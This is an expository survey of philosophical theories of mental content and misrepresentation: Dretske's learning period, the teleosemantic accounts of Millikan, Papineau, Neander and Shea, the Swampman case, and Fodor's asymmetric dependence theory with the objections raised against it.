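Dretske allowed for error by distinguishing the information a symbol was developed to carry from the information a particular token carries. He compared this to a map. A patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place, even if the map-maker was mistaken and the place is dry, because map-makers use blue ink to carry information about water. Nobody assigns such a job to a structure in the brain, but Dretske thought that learning could give it one.

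Suppose a child is learning what a bird is. Her teacher shows her birds and other things, and tells her when she is right. Eventually she develops an inner structure that responds to the information that something is a bird. Dretske wrote that how this happens was, as far as he was concerned, a miracle. The teacher makes sure the birds are close and clear enough for the child to receive this information, so during the learning period the structure occurs only when there is a bird. From then on it means *bird*. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", this new token of the structure has the meaning its type acquired in training, but it doesn't carry the information that there is a bird, and her thought is false.

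On this account, the woman in the garden can make mistakes. When she was small, her parents showed her dogs in daylight, and "dog" occurred only in response to dogs, so the probability of a dog given the symbol was 1. The five foxes came later, and each caused a false thought.

All the samples of water from which a child learns "water" contain oxygen atoms, so every signal in her training also carries the information that oxygen is present. Dretske therefore had to explain why "water" doesn't mean *oxygen*. He proposed testing her with things that contain oxygen but aren't water, such as rust and air. She won't call them water, which shows that her training has made her sensitive to water and not to oxygen.

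### The fox that never came

Fodor called the learning period "ingenious but hopeless". He argued that there is no moment when a person stops learning a symbol and begins to use it in earnest. A child corrects her use of "dog" for years, and Dretske himself says that concepts may be refined over time. Yet on his account, what "dog" means depends on when learning ends. If a fox causes "dog" the day after, the child has made a mistake, but if it does so the day before and nothing changes, foxes are part of what she means.

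He also objected that the proposal covers only learned symbols. If an animal is born with an inner state for predators, Dretske cannot say that the state has occurred falsely. Cohen reports a further objection from Barry Loewer. Many children learn "aardvark" entirely from picture books, so the symbol carries information about pictures of aardvarks throughout the learning period, but the children end up with a word for the animal.

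In his main objection, Fodor grants Dretske a perfect learning period, in which only dogs cause a child to token "dog". Suppose that the day after her training ends, a fox causes her to token "dog". According to Dretske, this token is false. But if the same fox had appeared during her training, it would have caused "dog" then too, since her brain was the same. If we count what would have happened as well as what did, her training connected "dog" with dogs or foxes, so the token means *dog or fox* and is true.

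Dretske himself relies on cases that never arose in training, so it would be inconsistent for him to answer that a fox that never came can't affect what the child learned. He used her response to rust, which played no part in her training, to show what she meant by "water", and the same test with a fox shows that by "dog" she means *dog or fox*. He also needs such cases. The child met perhaps a dozen dogs, and "dog" applies to millions that she has never seen. If only the dogs in her training counted, the symbol would mean *one of those dozen*. Dretske needs to include the other dogs she would have responded to but not the foxes, and her responses alone don't distinguish them.

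The obvious difference between the two is that the teacher would have corrected the child if the fox had appeared during training. Fodor considers this answer but thinks that neither he nor Dretske can accept it. Dretske held that the correlation between a symbol and the world determines content, whereas this answer makes content depend on what the teacher means to reward. The teacher's intention is also already about dogs, so the theory, like Kripke's baptism, would explain how a symbol comes to be about something only by relying on a mind that can already think about it.

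This objection applies to the teacher's intentions, not to correction itself. A child who throws a stick for a fox won't get it back, which might discourage her from treating foxes as dogs even if nobody intends it to. Dretske later gave up the learning period and appealed instead to the function a state acquires because of what it indicates.

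## From 1984: content from biological function and learning

A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, and a jammed fuel gauge still has the function of showing how much petrol is left. *Teleosemantic* theories explain error by appealing to functions, which a thing can have without performing. They hold that "dog" means dog because of what the symbol, or whatever uses it, is supposed to do. When a fox causes a "dog" token, the token is false because something has failed to do what it is supposed to do. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau both published theories of this kind in 1984. Dretske's learning period had not explained error, and he turned to a teleosemantic theory in 1986.

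### Functions that nobody intended

Most teleosemanticists use an *etiological* account of function, on which a trait's function depends on its causal history rather than on a maker's intentions. Hearts both pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only pumping is their function, because animals have hearts today as a result of ancestral hearts keeping animals alive by pumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes a definition that Karen Neander gave in 1991. In outline, an item's function is to do what items of its type did that added to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for it. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) defends a similar notion.

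The definition mentions no thoughts or purposes, and it leaves room for failure. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because of what ancestral glands did. An item can also have a function it rarely performs. Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function. Cummins had proposed in 1975 that a part's function is whatever it contributes to the working of the system that contains it. This suits a heart that pumps, but a heart that contributes nothing would seem to have no function to fail at.

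### The bacterium and the bar magnet

Dretske now said that a state represents whatever it has the function of *indicating*. Indicating is carrying information in his earlier sense, except that the definition no longer mentions what the receiver already knows. A state can't indicate a condition that doesn't hold, but it can have the function of indicating that condition and still occur when the condition doesn't hold. Dretske hoped to explain misrepresentation as a failure of this kind.

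He applied the idea to some marine bacteria that can't survive in oxygen-rich water. Each contains tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward towards the north, so a bacterium that follows its magnets swims down to the sediment on the sea floor, where there is little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead it up into oxygen-rich water, which kills it.

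Dretske saw that whether this is a natural case of error depends on how we describe the magnets' function. If their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, the bar magnet makes them misrepresent. If it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field around them, they are working correctly, because the bar magnet has changed that field. Ancestral magnets indicated where there was no oxygen by indicating the direction of the field, so the history of selection seems to support both descriptions. A second sense, say for light, wouldn't help, because the bacterium's state might then have the function of indicating *northward field or dim light*, which is the disjunction problem again.

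In 1986 Dretske answered that a state has a definite content only in a creature that can learn new signs of the same thing. A dog can learn to expect food from a smell, a bell or the sight of a bowl, and could go on learning other signs indefinitely. Since there is no fixed list of signs for its inner state to indicate, the state represents the food. Critics doubt that this works, because at any given time the dog has learned only a limited number of signs. His view would also mean that the sensory states an animal is born with have no definite content. By 1988 Dretske seems to have decided that not all content requires learning, but he still thought learning necessary for content that explains what an animal does.

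On the 1988 account, a state gets its function when learning connects it to a movement because of what the state indicates. When a child throws a stick and a dog brings it back, her pleasure strengthens the connection between her inner state and the throw because the state indicated a dog. The state's function no longer depends on what a teacher intends. But the state still has to indicate dogs with a probability of 1 while the child is learning, and Dretske still has to say which conditions make that so.

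### What the user of a signal needs

Millikan reached a definite answer about the bacterium by asking how the rest of the organism uses the magnets. She set out her theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and more briefly in "Biosemantics" (1989). In one of her examples, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. The first beaver is the *producer* of the signal and the others are its *consumers*. Diving helped ancestral beavers when there was danger and otherwise wasted energy, so the splash means danger here and now.

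Producers and consumers can also be parts of one animal. Millikan holds that a state represents the condition that must hold for its consumer to perform its function in the *Normal* way. She capitalizes the word because it refers to how things went on the past occasions that explain why consumers of this kind have survived, which may not be how things usually go.

In the bacterium, the consumer is whatever moves the organism in the direction its magnets point. This helped ancestral bacteria only when that direction led away from oxygen, so the magnets' position means, roughly, that oxygen-free water is this way. When the bar magnet redirects the magnets, that content is false. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* point out that oxygen does not cause the magnets' orientation. On Millikan's theory, then, a state can represent something that has no effect on it, which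 ordinary causal theories do not allow.

Her theory treats the frog in the same way. A frog snaps its tongue at any small, dark thing that moves past, including a lead pellet. Its visual system produces a state that triggers the snap, and the system that controls the snap is the consumer. Ancestral snaps kept frogs alive when they brought in food, so the state means that there is frog food here now, and it is false when a pellet causes it. The state does not represent the image on the frog's retina, because retinal images have never nourished frogs.

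On this theory, signals can be wrong most of the time. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they respond by running into trees, looking up and looking down, respectively. Papineau considers a hypothetical case in which clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the eagle calls. A needless glance upwards does a monkey little harm, but missing an eagle could kill it. The call still means eagle, because looking up has saved monkeys only when an eagle was there. With Dretske's probabilities, by contrast, 95 dogs and 5 foxes were enough to change the meaning from *dog* to *dog or fox*.

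A signal can also have content without a history of its own. When a honey bee finds nectar, it dances for the other bees, and the direction and length of part of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of the nectar. Selection favoured this whole system of dances, so even a dance that no bee has danced before has content. Papineau thinks that thoughts can be new in the same way. His example is "old tables make good toothpicks", which probably nobody had thought until he wrote it down.

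That leaves the concepts from which we make up such thoughts. Fodor objected that natural selection might enlarge or fold a brain but could hardly act on single symbols, and that if it did we would have innate ideas of skyscrapers and film stars. Most teleosemanticists therefore let functions come from learning too, since learning also keeps some states and discards others because of their effects. (Whether training a machine could give its states functions became a live question with language models.)

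Papineau's own theory starts from desires. A desire's content is the result that selection or learning favoured it for producing, and a belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desire. If hunger and a belief together lead someone to go to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that person also relies on beliefs about where the fridge is and whether they can walk, so Papineau has to compare the many sets of beliefs in which a single belief occurs. A desire to change the past is harder for him to explain, because no desire has ever produced that result.

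### Infected flies and red sunrises

Neander objected that Millikan's account makes contents too specific. An infected fly would not have helped the frog, and neither would a healthy one if a crow had been standing nearby. So the condition for success seems to be *uninfected food with no crow nearby*, which is too much for a frog to represent. Millikan replied that the frog's visual system can't have the function of producing a state with that content, because it can't detect signs of infection or of crows. The reply is plausible, but it relies on the producer's abilities, whereas her earlier statements of the theory seemed to make content depend on the consumer.

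Paul Pietroski raised a different difficulty in 1992 with an imaginary species, the kimu, whose only predators, the snorf, hunt in the valleys at dawn. A mutation lets some kimu detect red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, so the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks the resulting mental state plainly means *red*. On Millikan's theory it means something like *no snorf here*, although the kimu might not recognise a snorf in front of them, and would approach a crowd of snorf around a red flag.

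Millikan accepts this result. Papineau defends it by pointing out that in the story the state only gets kimu up hills. If they also used it to find apples and avoid blood, it would have to suit all these purposes and might then mean *red*. This seems a fair answer for creatures as simple as the kimu, though it implies that a state's content can change when an animal finds more uses for it.

### Fodor's own functional theory

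Papineau lists Fodor among the first teleosemanticists. Fodor wrote "Psychosemantics, or: Where Do Truth Conditions Come From?" in the mid-1980s but published it only in 1990, after he had abandoned its theory. The theory was meant to solve the disjunction problem and the problem that most cats never cause "cat" because nobody sees them. Fodor proposed that "cat" means cat if a thinker whose cognitive system is working as it should, in the best conditions for finding out, would token "cat" in her beliefs when and only when there was a cat. Evolution would explain what it is for the system to work as it should.

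He gave this up for several reasons. A mind that is working properly may not always believe what is true, since one of its functions might be to repress painful truths. Papineau replies to objections of this kind that a belief can have two functions, as ears can serve both for hearing and for losing heat. An inflated idea of our own popularity may keep us cheerful, but it also has the function of guiding what we do, and someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 needs her belief that she is popular to be true.

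The appeal to the best conditions also raised a problem. Cummins discusses the proposal in *Covariance II*, a chapter of his book. Whether a cat in plain view makes someone think "cat" depends on her other beliefs, such as whether she thinks it is a lifelike toy. So we can't describe the best conditions without mentioning the contents of her other thoughts.

Fodor's best-known objection to basing content on biological function was that natural selection doesn't settle what a state is for. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that in the frog's pond all flies are small, dark moving things and all small, dark moving things are flies. A frog that snaps at flies there gets the same meals as one that snaps at small, dark moving things. We can say that selection favoured a fly detector or a detector of small, dark moving things, and whether the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet depends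 on which we say. If that choice is up to us, the theory has not explained content in naturalistic terms.

Sober had an answer to part of this. In his example, a toy sorts balls by letting them fall through holes of different sizes, and all the smallest balls, and no others, are green. The balls that reach the bottom are small and green, but they got there because they were small. Selection can distinguish properties that always go together if only one of them makes the difference. Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini later denied this in *What Darwin Got Wrong*, arguing that there can't be selection for just one of two perfectly correlated traits. Sober replied in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010).

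The frog is a harder case than the toy because both properties made a difference. Flies set off the snap because they were small, dark and moving, and they kept the frog alive because they were food. Millikan takes the content to be food. Pellets never helped a frog, so the explanation of its success has to mention food. Neander thinks the content is something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eyes and brain don't respond to nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had.

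The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute with rabbits that freeze when certain neurons respond to a dog. Fodor can say that these neurons are for detecting dog-look-alikes, and Millikan can reply that look-alikes don't eat rabbits. Nicholas Agar (1993) argues that a full explanation of why the rabbits survived would mention both facts. The neurons would then mean *predator that looks like this*, and the frog's state would mean *small, dark, moving food*. Papineau offers a third option, that the frog's state means *flying insect*, because the system that controls the tongue has the job of catching flying insects and isn't at fault if the stomach fails to digest them. These philosophers agree about how frogs evolved and still give the state four different contents, which suggests some support for Fodor's objection that evolutionary history doesn't settle content.

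### Toads and cardboard worms

Neander thinks scientific work on toads supports her answer. From the late 1960s the neuroethologist Jörg-Peter Ewert moved small pieces of black cardboard past toads at a constant speed and counted how often the toads turned to catch them. He started with a small square. When he lengthened it in the direction of its movement, like a crawling worm, the toads responded more, up to a point. When he lengthened it across the direction of movement instead, like a worm moving upright, they responded less and then not at all. They also turned to catch small squares but moved away from large ones.

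Ewert and his colleagues also recorded from single cells in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes. When a bar 2.5 mm wide and 20 mm long moved lengthwise, a type of cell called T5.2 fired a burst just before the toad turned towards the bar. When the same bar moved sideways, the cell hardly fired and the toad stayed still. After the researchers damaged a neighbouring region that normally inhibits these cells, the same cell fired strongly when the bar moved sideways, and the toad turned to catch it.

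The experiments show that a toad recognises prey by its shape in relation to its movement. Cardboard works as well as a worm, so the cells don't respond to food as such. Neander argues that an account of how toads see must therefore say that these cells represent a configuration of visible features, roughly *something small, dark and moving*. In her theory, a sensory state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. Light from the worm also causes the state, but selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the worm, not the other way round, so the state represents a feature of the worm.

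On this view, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake, because the pellet is small, dark and moving. A frog with damage to the thalamus will snap at an experimenter's hand or its own legs, which is an error. If we apply the theory to the bacterium, its magnets represent the direction of the local magnetic field, because that is what they respond to, so the bar magnet causes no error either.

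One of Ewert's findings complicates this. Toads that had eaten mealworms from an experimenter's hand came to treat the hand as prey. They behaved like the damaged animals, but with good reason, since hands had brought them food. Both groups are wrong about the hand if the toads' functions come only from evolution, but the trained toads may be right if learning can add functions.

Neander defended the theory in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), which Martinez, in a review of the same title, calls the first book-length defence of a theory based on producers. According to another review, *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, her main argument is that cognitive scientists already explain perception by functions of carrying information, and so are committed to states that are about things and can go wrong. But Millikan can accept everything Ewert found. The cells respond to a shape and the toad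 needs food, but the experiments don't show which of these facts gives a state its meaning. A critic can add that Ewert explained how toads catch worms by what the cells do now, without using the history of selection.

Neander's theory also covers only sensory states. It explains a damaged frog's error better than it explains why a woman with good eyes mistakes a fox for a dog, because her eyes may have responded correctly to everything they could detect. As Millikan pointed out, tomorrow has never caused anyone's thought of tomorrow, so concepts of that kind will need a different account.

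Peter Schulte extends the theory by appealing to perceptual constancy. White paper looks white in sunlight and in shade, although it reflects very different light, and Schulte thinks such abilities help explain why perception represents the paper and not the light. PhilArchive lists a forthcoming paper by Lance Balthazar that uses colour constancy itself and the chemistry of colour to raise problems for this account.

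### Shea's pluralism

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines several of these ideas. On his account, a system has representations if it produces a certain kind of result by means of inner parts that stand in a usable relation to the world. Some parts correlate with things outside, while others are related to one another as things outside are, like the points on a map. The result must be *robust*, meaning that the system produces it in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. Natural selection, learning or the system's own survival must also have *stabilised* it. Shea doesn't require a separate producer and consumer, which suits brains, where most parts do both jobs.

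By the first test, a plant's behavior isn't robust if it closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, but a plant that also closes them when the light changes narrowly qualifies. Tyler Burge had already objected that teleosemantic theories imply that plants and bacteria have representations, though attributing content to them explains nothing that biology doesn't already explain. Some teleosemanticists accept this implication. Schulte instead limits representation to animals with perceptual constancies, which excludes the bacterium that Dretske began with.

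### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the particles form an exact physical copy of him. This *Swampman* walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Since Swampman didn't come from Davidson or any ancestor, no process of selection or learning has shaped him. On an etiological account his heart has no function, and on a standard teleosemantic theory he has no thoughts, although nobody who knew Davidson could tell the difference. Davidson, who had a historical theory of his own, accepted a similar conclusion. If content depended only on a program or on roles inside the head, Swampman would have all of Davidson's thoughts from the start.

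Most people find it hard to believe that Swampman thinks nothing. Millikan and Neander answer that this intuition is wrong. People once found it natural to call whales fish, and it may seem possible for water not to be H2O, but investigation can correct us about both. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye has a history of selection, so we assume one when we look at Swampman's eyes. Consciousness makes this answer harder to accept. If Swampman is physically just like Davidson, he presumably has sensations of red. It then seems to him that something is red, and that is a state with content. Neander and Papineau reply that a creature could be conscious without representing anything, but this claim also needs an argument.

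Intuitions about Swampman also depend on where he is. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* considers what we would say if he appeared in a place without oxygen or familiar things, where the light carried no information about his surroundings. Even people who think the ordinary Swampman has thoughts would credit him with few or none. So they may be responding to how well his abilities fit the world around him, and that fit doesn't require a history.

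Papineau once gave the first answer and now prefers another. He claims only that in the actual world, representing creatures have a history of selection in common. He thinks that imagining a Swampman with thoughts no more refutes this than imagining water made of XYZ refutes the claim that water is H2O. He admits that if a Swampman actually turned up, teleosemantics would be false. An opponent can then ask why history should be part of what representation is. If Swampman believes that there is beer in the fridge, the belief will get him a beer when it is true, whatever happened in the past. Papineau replies that all real representers have such a history, and that in practice nobody can work out how a complicated system functions without asking what its parts are for. Asking that is useful in biology, but its usefulness doesn't show that the parts get their content from having been useful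 in the past rather than from what they do now.

Other theorists change the account of functions. Bence Nanay proposes that a trait has the function of doing whatever *would* add to the organism's fitness. On this view, Swampman's eyes and thoughts have functions as soon as he exists, though critics doubt that this is a good theory of functions. Shea still bases functions on the past, but he counts contributions to a system's own survival, so Swampman could acquire representations by finding food and staying out of the road, without any evolutionary history.

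## 1987 to 1990: Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor proposed a theory on which content depends on neither evolution nor learning. He revised it in "A Theory of Content, II" (1990). On this theory, foxes can cause the mental symbol "dog" only because dogs can, but dogs would still cause it if foxes no longer did. Fodor called this relation *asymmetric dependence*, and he thought it explained why "dog" means dog and not dog-or-fox.

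Forged banknotes depend on real ones in a similar way. Shops accept good forgeries only because they accept real notes, but they would still accept real notes if shopkeepers learned to spot the forgeries.

### Robustness

Fodor aimed to state, in naturalistic terms, "sufficient conditions for one bit of the world to be about another bit" (quoted in Bogdan 1989, *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?*). A symbol that meets a sufficient condition for meaning dog means dog, but other symbols might get their content in some other way, so the failure of "and" to meet the condition is no objection. A counterexample would have to meet the condition for meaning dog but mean something else, or nothing. Fodor applied the condition only to simple symbols, since a complex symbol such as "brown dog" can get its content from its parts.

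Fodor also wanted to explain the *robustness* of meaning. A barking dog can cause "dog", but so can a lead hanging on a hook, a childhood memory or a question about Fido. He wrote that "cow" tokens have many causes but "they all mean cow for all that". Information isn't robust, because if several kinds of thing can produce a signal, it doesn't carry the information that any particular one of them is present. Information is also everywhere, while very few things have meaning. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, quotes Fodor's summary: "Information is ubiquitous but not robust; meaning is robust but not ubiquitous."

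Robustness gave Fodor a new objection to theories that look for special circumstances in which only dogs cause "dog", such as Stampe's normal conditions or Dretske's learning period. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, calls these "type 1" situations. A theorist could perhaps describe circumstances that exclude mistakes, but they would also have to exclude trains of thought. Someone thinking about an old western may start thinking about horses when there is no horse in sight, and her mind is working as it should. A biologist might be able to specify the conditions under which a mind makes no errors, but could hardly specify conditions under which a healthy mind never lets one thought lead to another.

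Fodor therefore accepted that many things cause "dog" in any circumstances, and looked for a difference among the causes.

### The conditions of 1990

Uslu (2024), in *Fodor’s Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, and Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, both give the conditions that Fodor published in 1990. Applied to dogs, they are that "dog" means dog if

1. it is a law that dogs cause tokens of "dog";
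2. dogs have actually caused some tokens of "dog"; and
3. if anything other than dogs, as such, actually causes tokens of "dog", the fact that it does so depends asymmetrically on the fact that dogs do.

Mariano lists a further condition, that things other than dogs have actually caused some tokens of "dog". Uslu reports that Adams and Aizawa thought Fodor had assumed this without listing it.

Without the further condition, too many things would have meaning. Suppose that rain makes a river rise and the risen river floods a cellar. Rain floods the cellar only because a risen river does, but a risen river would flood it even without rain, since melting snow could also raise the river. The connection between rain and the floods depends asymmetrically on the connection between the river and the floods, yet nobody thinks that a flooded cellar means *the river has risen* in the way that a thought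 could. Fodor's answer to such cases is that every flood caused by rain is also caused by the river, so the floods aren't robust. If a burst pipe sometimes flooded the cellar too, there would be floods that the river didn't cause. But those floods would fail the third condition on the list, because the pipe's power to flood the cellar wouldn't depend on the river's.

The requirement that dogs have actually caused some tokens of "dog" excludes words for things that don't exist, such as "unicorn", because those things can't have caused any tokens. Fodor thought that a law could still connect being a unicorn with causing tokens of "unicorn", so a version of the theory without this requirement might cover the word. He was also offering only sufficient conditions, so a symbol that fails them can still have a meaning.

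### Laws about dogs

The conditions concern laws because single events don't depend on one another in the way Fodor needs. Last night's fox caused a token of "dog", and would have done so even if every dog in the neighbourhood had been asleep indoors. In Fodor's view, foxes can cause "dog" at all only because dogs can. Laws also cover the many dogs that nobody has seen, which have never caused anyone to think anything.

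Fodor takes a law to be a relation between properties. The law for "dog" relates the property of being a dog to the property of causing tokens of "dog". Fido causes these tokens because he is a dog, not because he is brown or belongs to the neighbours.

These laws, unlike those of fundamental physics, can have exceptions and still explain things. Putnam's *A Theory of Reference*, which is critical of Fodor, compares them to a geologist's generalisation that rocks of one stratum lie below rocks of another, other things being equal.

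*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* points out that the laws also cover the symbols of an individual thinker. So to imagine "breaking" the law that dogs cause "dog", we only have to imagine a change in the thinker or in how she is connected with dogs, not a different physics.

### Breaking the dog law and the fox law

To test whether one law depends on another, we ask whether the first would still hold if the second didn't. When the woman took a fox for a dog at dusk, the fox caused "dog" in her because it looked like a dog, which is also how dogs cause it. If things that look like dogs no longer caused "dog" in her, dogs would stop causing it, and so would foxes, because they have no other way of doing so. If instead she learned to tell foxes from dogs, foxes would stop causing "dog", but dogs would still cause it. The fox law therefore depends on the dog law but not the reverse, so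 "dog" means dog, and the token that the fox caused was false.

Where the break comes matters. If dogs merely changed their appearance, foxes would go on causing "dog" as before, so the test works only if we break the connection between the doglike look and the symbol. (In *Covariance II*, Cummins objects to breaking the dog law at one point and the fox law at another.)

Fodor's exact statement of the test uses possible worlds, which are ways things might have been. Some of these worlds are more like the actual world, or "nearer" to it, than others. There must be a world in which only dogs cause "dog", and it must be nearer to ours than any world in which other things cause "dog" and dogs don't.

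Fodor added the comparison of distance to answer an objection from Ned Block. In some possible world, the shape or sound we use for "cow" means *tree*. Trees cause it there and cows don't, so it can't be true that nothing ever causes the symbol unless cows do. Fodor answered that Block had imagined two separate changes, one in which cows stop causing the symbol and another in which trees start to. A world with only the first change is nearer to ours, and there, Fodor says, nothing causes the symbol. He was never happy with talk of possible worlds, since he thought relations between properties were more basic than facts about what would have happened to particular things, but he used it because he had nothing better.

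### *Dog or fox*, Fido and smoke

The test must also rule out the possibility that "dog" means *dog or fox*. Suppose a farmer has a symbol that does mean *dog or fox*, because he worries about both animals killing his hens. If he learned to tell dogs from foxes more reliably, both would still cause his symbol. If dogs no longer caused it, foxes still would. *Covariance II* describes the links of such a symbol as on a par, since neither depends on the other. The woman's links are not, because she would stop applying "dog" to foxes once she could recognise them. She and the farmer may respond the same way to every animal they have met so far, but they mean different things because they would respond differently if they could tell the animals apart.

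The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the test to the rival law that dogs or foxes cause "dog". If the dog law fails, the rival law fails too, since foxes cause "dog" only because dogs do. If the rival law fails, dogs alone may still cause "dog". The encyclopedia notes that the matter is less simple and that Fodor gave two different answers, in 1987 and 1990. His 1990 answer was that "cow" means cow, and not cat or cow-or-cat, because cats would not cause "cow" if cows didn't.

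The question "What kind of animal is Fido?" causes "dog" in someone who knows Fido. If "dog" were no longer connected with dogs, the question would no longer cause it. If she forgot who Fido was, the question would stop causing "dog", but dogs would still cause it. So "dog" doesn't mean *dog or question about Fido*. The theory also doesn't imply that she has made a mistake, because it classifies causes by what they depend on, not by whether anything has gone wrong. The same reasoning applies to the western that makes someone think of horses.

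Fodor dealt similarly with things that come earlier in the causal chain. If a fire makes smoke and the smoke makes someone token "smoke", her token carries information about the fire, by Dretske's xerox principle. But if fires stopped producing smoke, smoke from other sources would still cause "smoke". If smoke stopped causing "smoke", fires would no longer cause it by way of smoke either. "Smoke" therefore means smoke and not fire. (The image on the retina is harder for Fodor, because it lies between the dog and the symbol.)

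### Pavlov's dogs

Pavlov's dogs salivated when they got food. After he repeatedly rang a bell at feeding time, they also salivated when they heard the bell. The bell came to have this effect only because food already had it, but food would have made them salivate without any bell. If Fodor had meant this kind of dependence, the dogs' salivation would seem to mean food, and their salivation at the bell would falsely represent food as present.

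Fodor discussed this case in 1987 and replied that the dependence has to be *synchronic*, meaning it must hold at a single time. Once a dog has learned to respond to the bell, the bell has its own connection with salivation. If food suddenly stopped making the dog salivate, the bell could still do so, at least until the dog got used to hearing it without being fed. By contrast, if doglike looks stopped causing "dog" in the woman today, foxes would stop causing it at the same moment, as the theory requires.

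For the same reason, the order in which someone learns things doesn't matter. Suppose that a girl learns to apply "dog" to dogs by watching only foxes. Her connection with dogs would then have come from her connection with foxes, but we wouldn't want to say that her symbol means *fox*. Under the theory, what the symbol means is determined by which connection depends on the other now. The theory also requires that dogs have actually caused some tokens of "dog", but not that they did so before foxes did.

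### Water, XYZ and robot cats

Fodor says Oscar's "water" isn't true of XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth, because Oscar intends the word to apply only to the same kind of stuff as the samples around him, which are all H2O. He would therefore apply it to XYZ only by mistaking XYZ for H2O. If he could tell the liquids apart, he would stop using the word for XYZ but go on calling H2O "water". The law connecting XYZ to Oscar's "water" therefore depends on the law connecting H2O to it, and not the other way round. For his twin, whose samples are all XYZ, the dependence runs in the opposite direction.

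An intention is itself about something, so Fodor seems to have used the notion he was trying to explain. Rønning suggests replacing the intention with a disposition, perhaps a psychological law that people apply words for kinds only to things that aren't obviously different. That would help if we could describe the disposition without saying that Oscar *takes* two samples to be the same stuff, since taking them to be the same is itself a thought about them.

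The explanation also assumes that someone could tell the liquids apart. Oscar couldn't in 1750, but a chemist with the right equipment could, and Fodor can appeal to what Oscar would do if he had that ability. If nobody could possibly tell H2O from XYZ, nothing could break one connection and leave the other, and "water" would be true of both. Fodor accepted this consequence. Rønning describes it as a form of *verificationism*, the view that there is no difference in meaning where nobody could find a difference, and reports that Fodor thought any causal theory would need some of it.

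Lynne Rudder Baker tested the theory with the case of a woman who lives among cats and robots that look just like cats. By accident, only robots have caused her to token "cat", until one day a real cat does. If "cat" means *cat*, the theory seems to have the dependence the wrong way round, since she had previously used the symbol only for robots. If it means *robot cat*, we are ignoring that real cats would have caused it all along. If it is true of both, the disjunction problem seems to have returned.

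Fodor accepted that her symbol is true of both cats and robots. He did not object to a symbol's being true of two kinds of thing, provided that this doesn't happen to every symbol. The accident matters because real cats were around and could have caused the symbol. If there had been only robots to learn it from, it would not have been true of cats. Dretske had reached the same conclusion about a planet with both H2O and XYZ.

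Suppose that the woman then discovers that some of her "cats" are robots and says she was wrong to call them cats. According to Fodor, she had applied the symbol correctly, since it was true of the robots. Her mistake was to think that everything she called a cat shared some property other than being a cat or a robot. He added that her symbol didn't express the concept *cat or robot*, because nobody can have that concept without the concepts *cat* and *robot*, and she had neither. This is consistent, but it means the theory needs something beyond what a symbol is true of to determine what the symbol means.

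### Without learning or selection

Fodor objected to Dretske that a fox could have caused "dog" during the training period, even if none did. This objection doesn't affect Fodor's own theory, which has no training period. What matters in his theory is whether foxes could cause "dog" now if dogs couldn't. The theory also allows an animal born with a symbol for predators to make mistakes with it, because it doesn't require the animal to have learned the symbol.

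The number of foxes doesn't matter either, though it did for Dretske. On Fodor's theory, foxes could cause most of her "dog" tokens and the symbol would still mean dog, as long as they did so only because dogs could.

Millikan's theory also allows a signal to be wrong most of the time, but it depends on what has helped the signal's user in the past, while Fodor's depends on what would cause the symbol if things changed. Rønning imagines moving a frog to a place where flies are bright and the small, dark things are not flies. The frog would snap at the small, dark things and ignore the flies. So flies normally set off the frog's inner state only because they are small and dark, and on Fodor's theory the state represents something small and dark. Neander reaches the same conclusion for different reasons. It implies, contrary to Millikan, that the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet.

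The two theories also differ about Swampman. He has no evolutionary history, but dogs would cause "dog" in him just as they did in Davidson, and foxes would do so only because dogs would. The 1990 conditions can give the symbol its content only after a dog and something else have each caused "dog" in him. A version without the requirement about actual causes would let him think about dogs from the start.

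Like the inner-role theorists, Fodor thought that a person's other beliefs affect what causes her symbols. Protons cause the symbol "proton" in a physicist only because she knows enough theory to recognise their traces on her instruments. *Covariance II* quotes his view that reliable control by protons is enough to give the symbol its content, whatever beliefs bring that control about.

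## After 1990: objections to asymmetric dependence and Fodor's later views

Fodor claimed only that meeting his conditions would be enough to make a symbol mean dog. Most of his critics in the 1990s argued that the symbols in people's heads don't meet these conditions, or that they do so only because they already mean something.

### Electrodes and drugs

Adams and Aizawa first criticised the 1990 conditions in *"X" means X* (1992). In *Fodorian semantics, pathologies, and "Block's problem"* (1993) they pressed what they called the Pathologies Problem. Suppose a woman's symbol "dog" is a certain pattern of firing in her neurons. A surgeon could set off that pattern with microelectrodes in her brain, even if dogs had no effect on her at all. But Fodor's theory requires every other cause of "dog" to depend on dogs. A drug, a blow to the head or a tumour might also set off the pattern without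 any help from dogs. Almost any brain event can probably be caused in some such way, so hardly any symbol in anyone's head would meet the condition.

Adams and Aizawa argue that the electrodes threaten the theory but that Block's earlier case, in which trees cause the symbol we use for cows, does not. The difference seems to be that electrodes could cause the symbol in the actual world, while trees cause it only in some other possible world.

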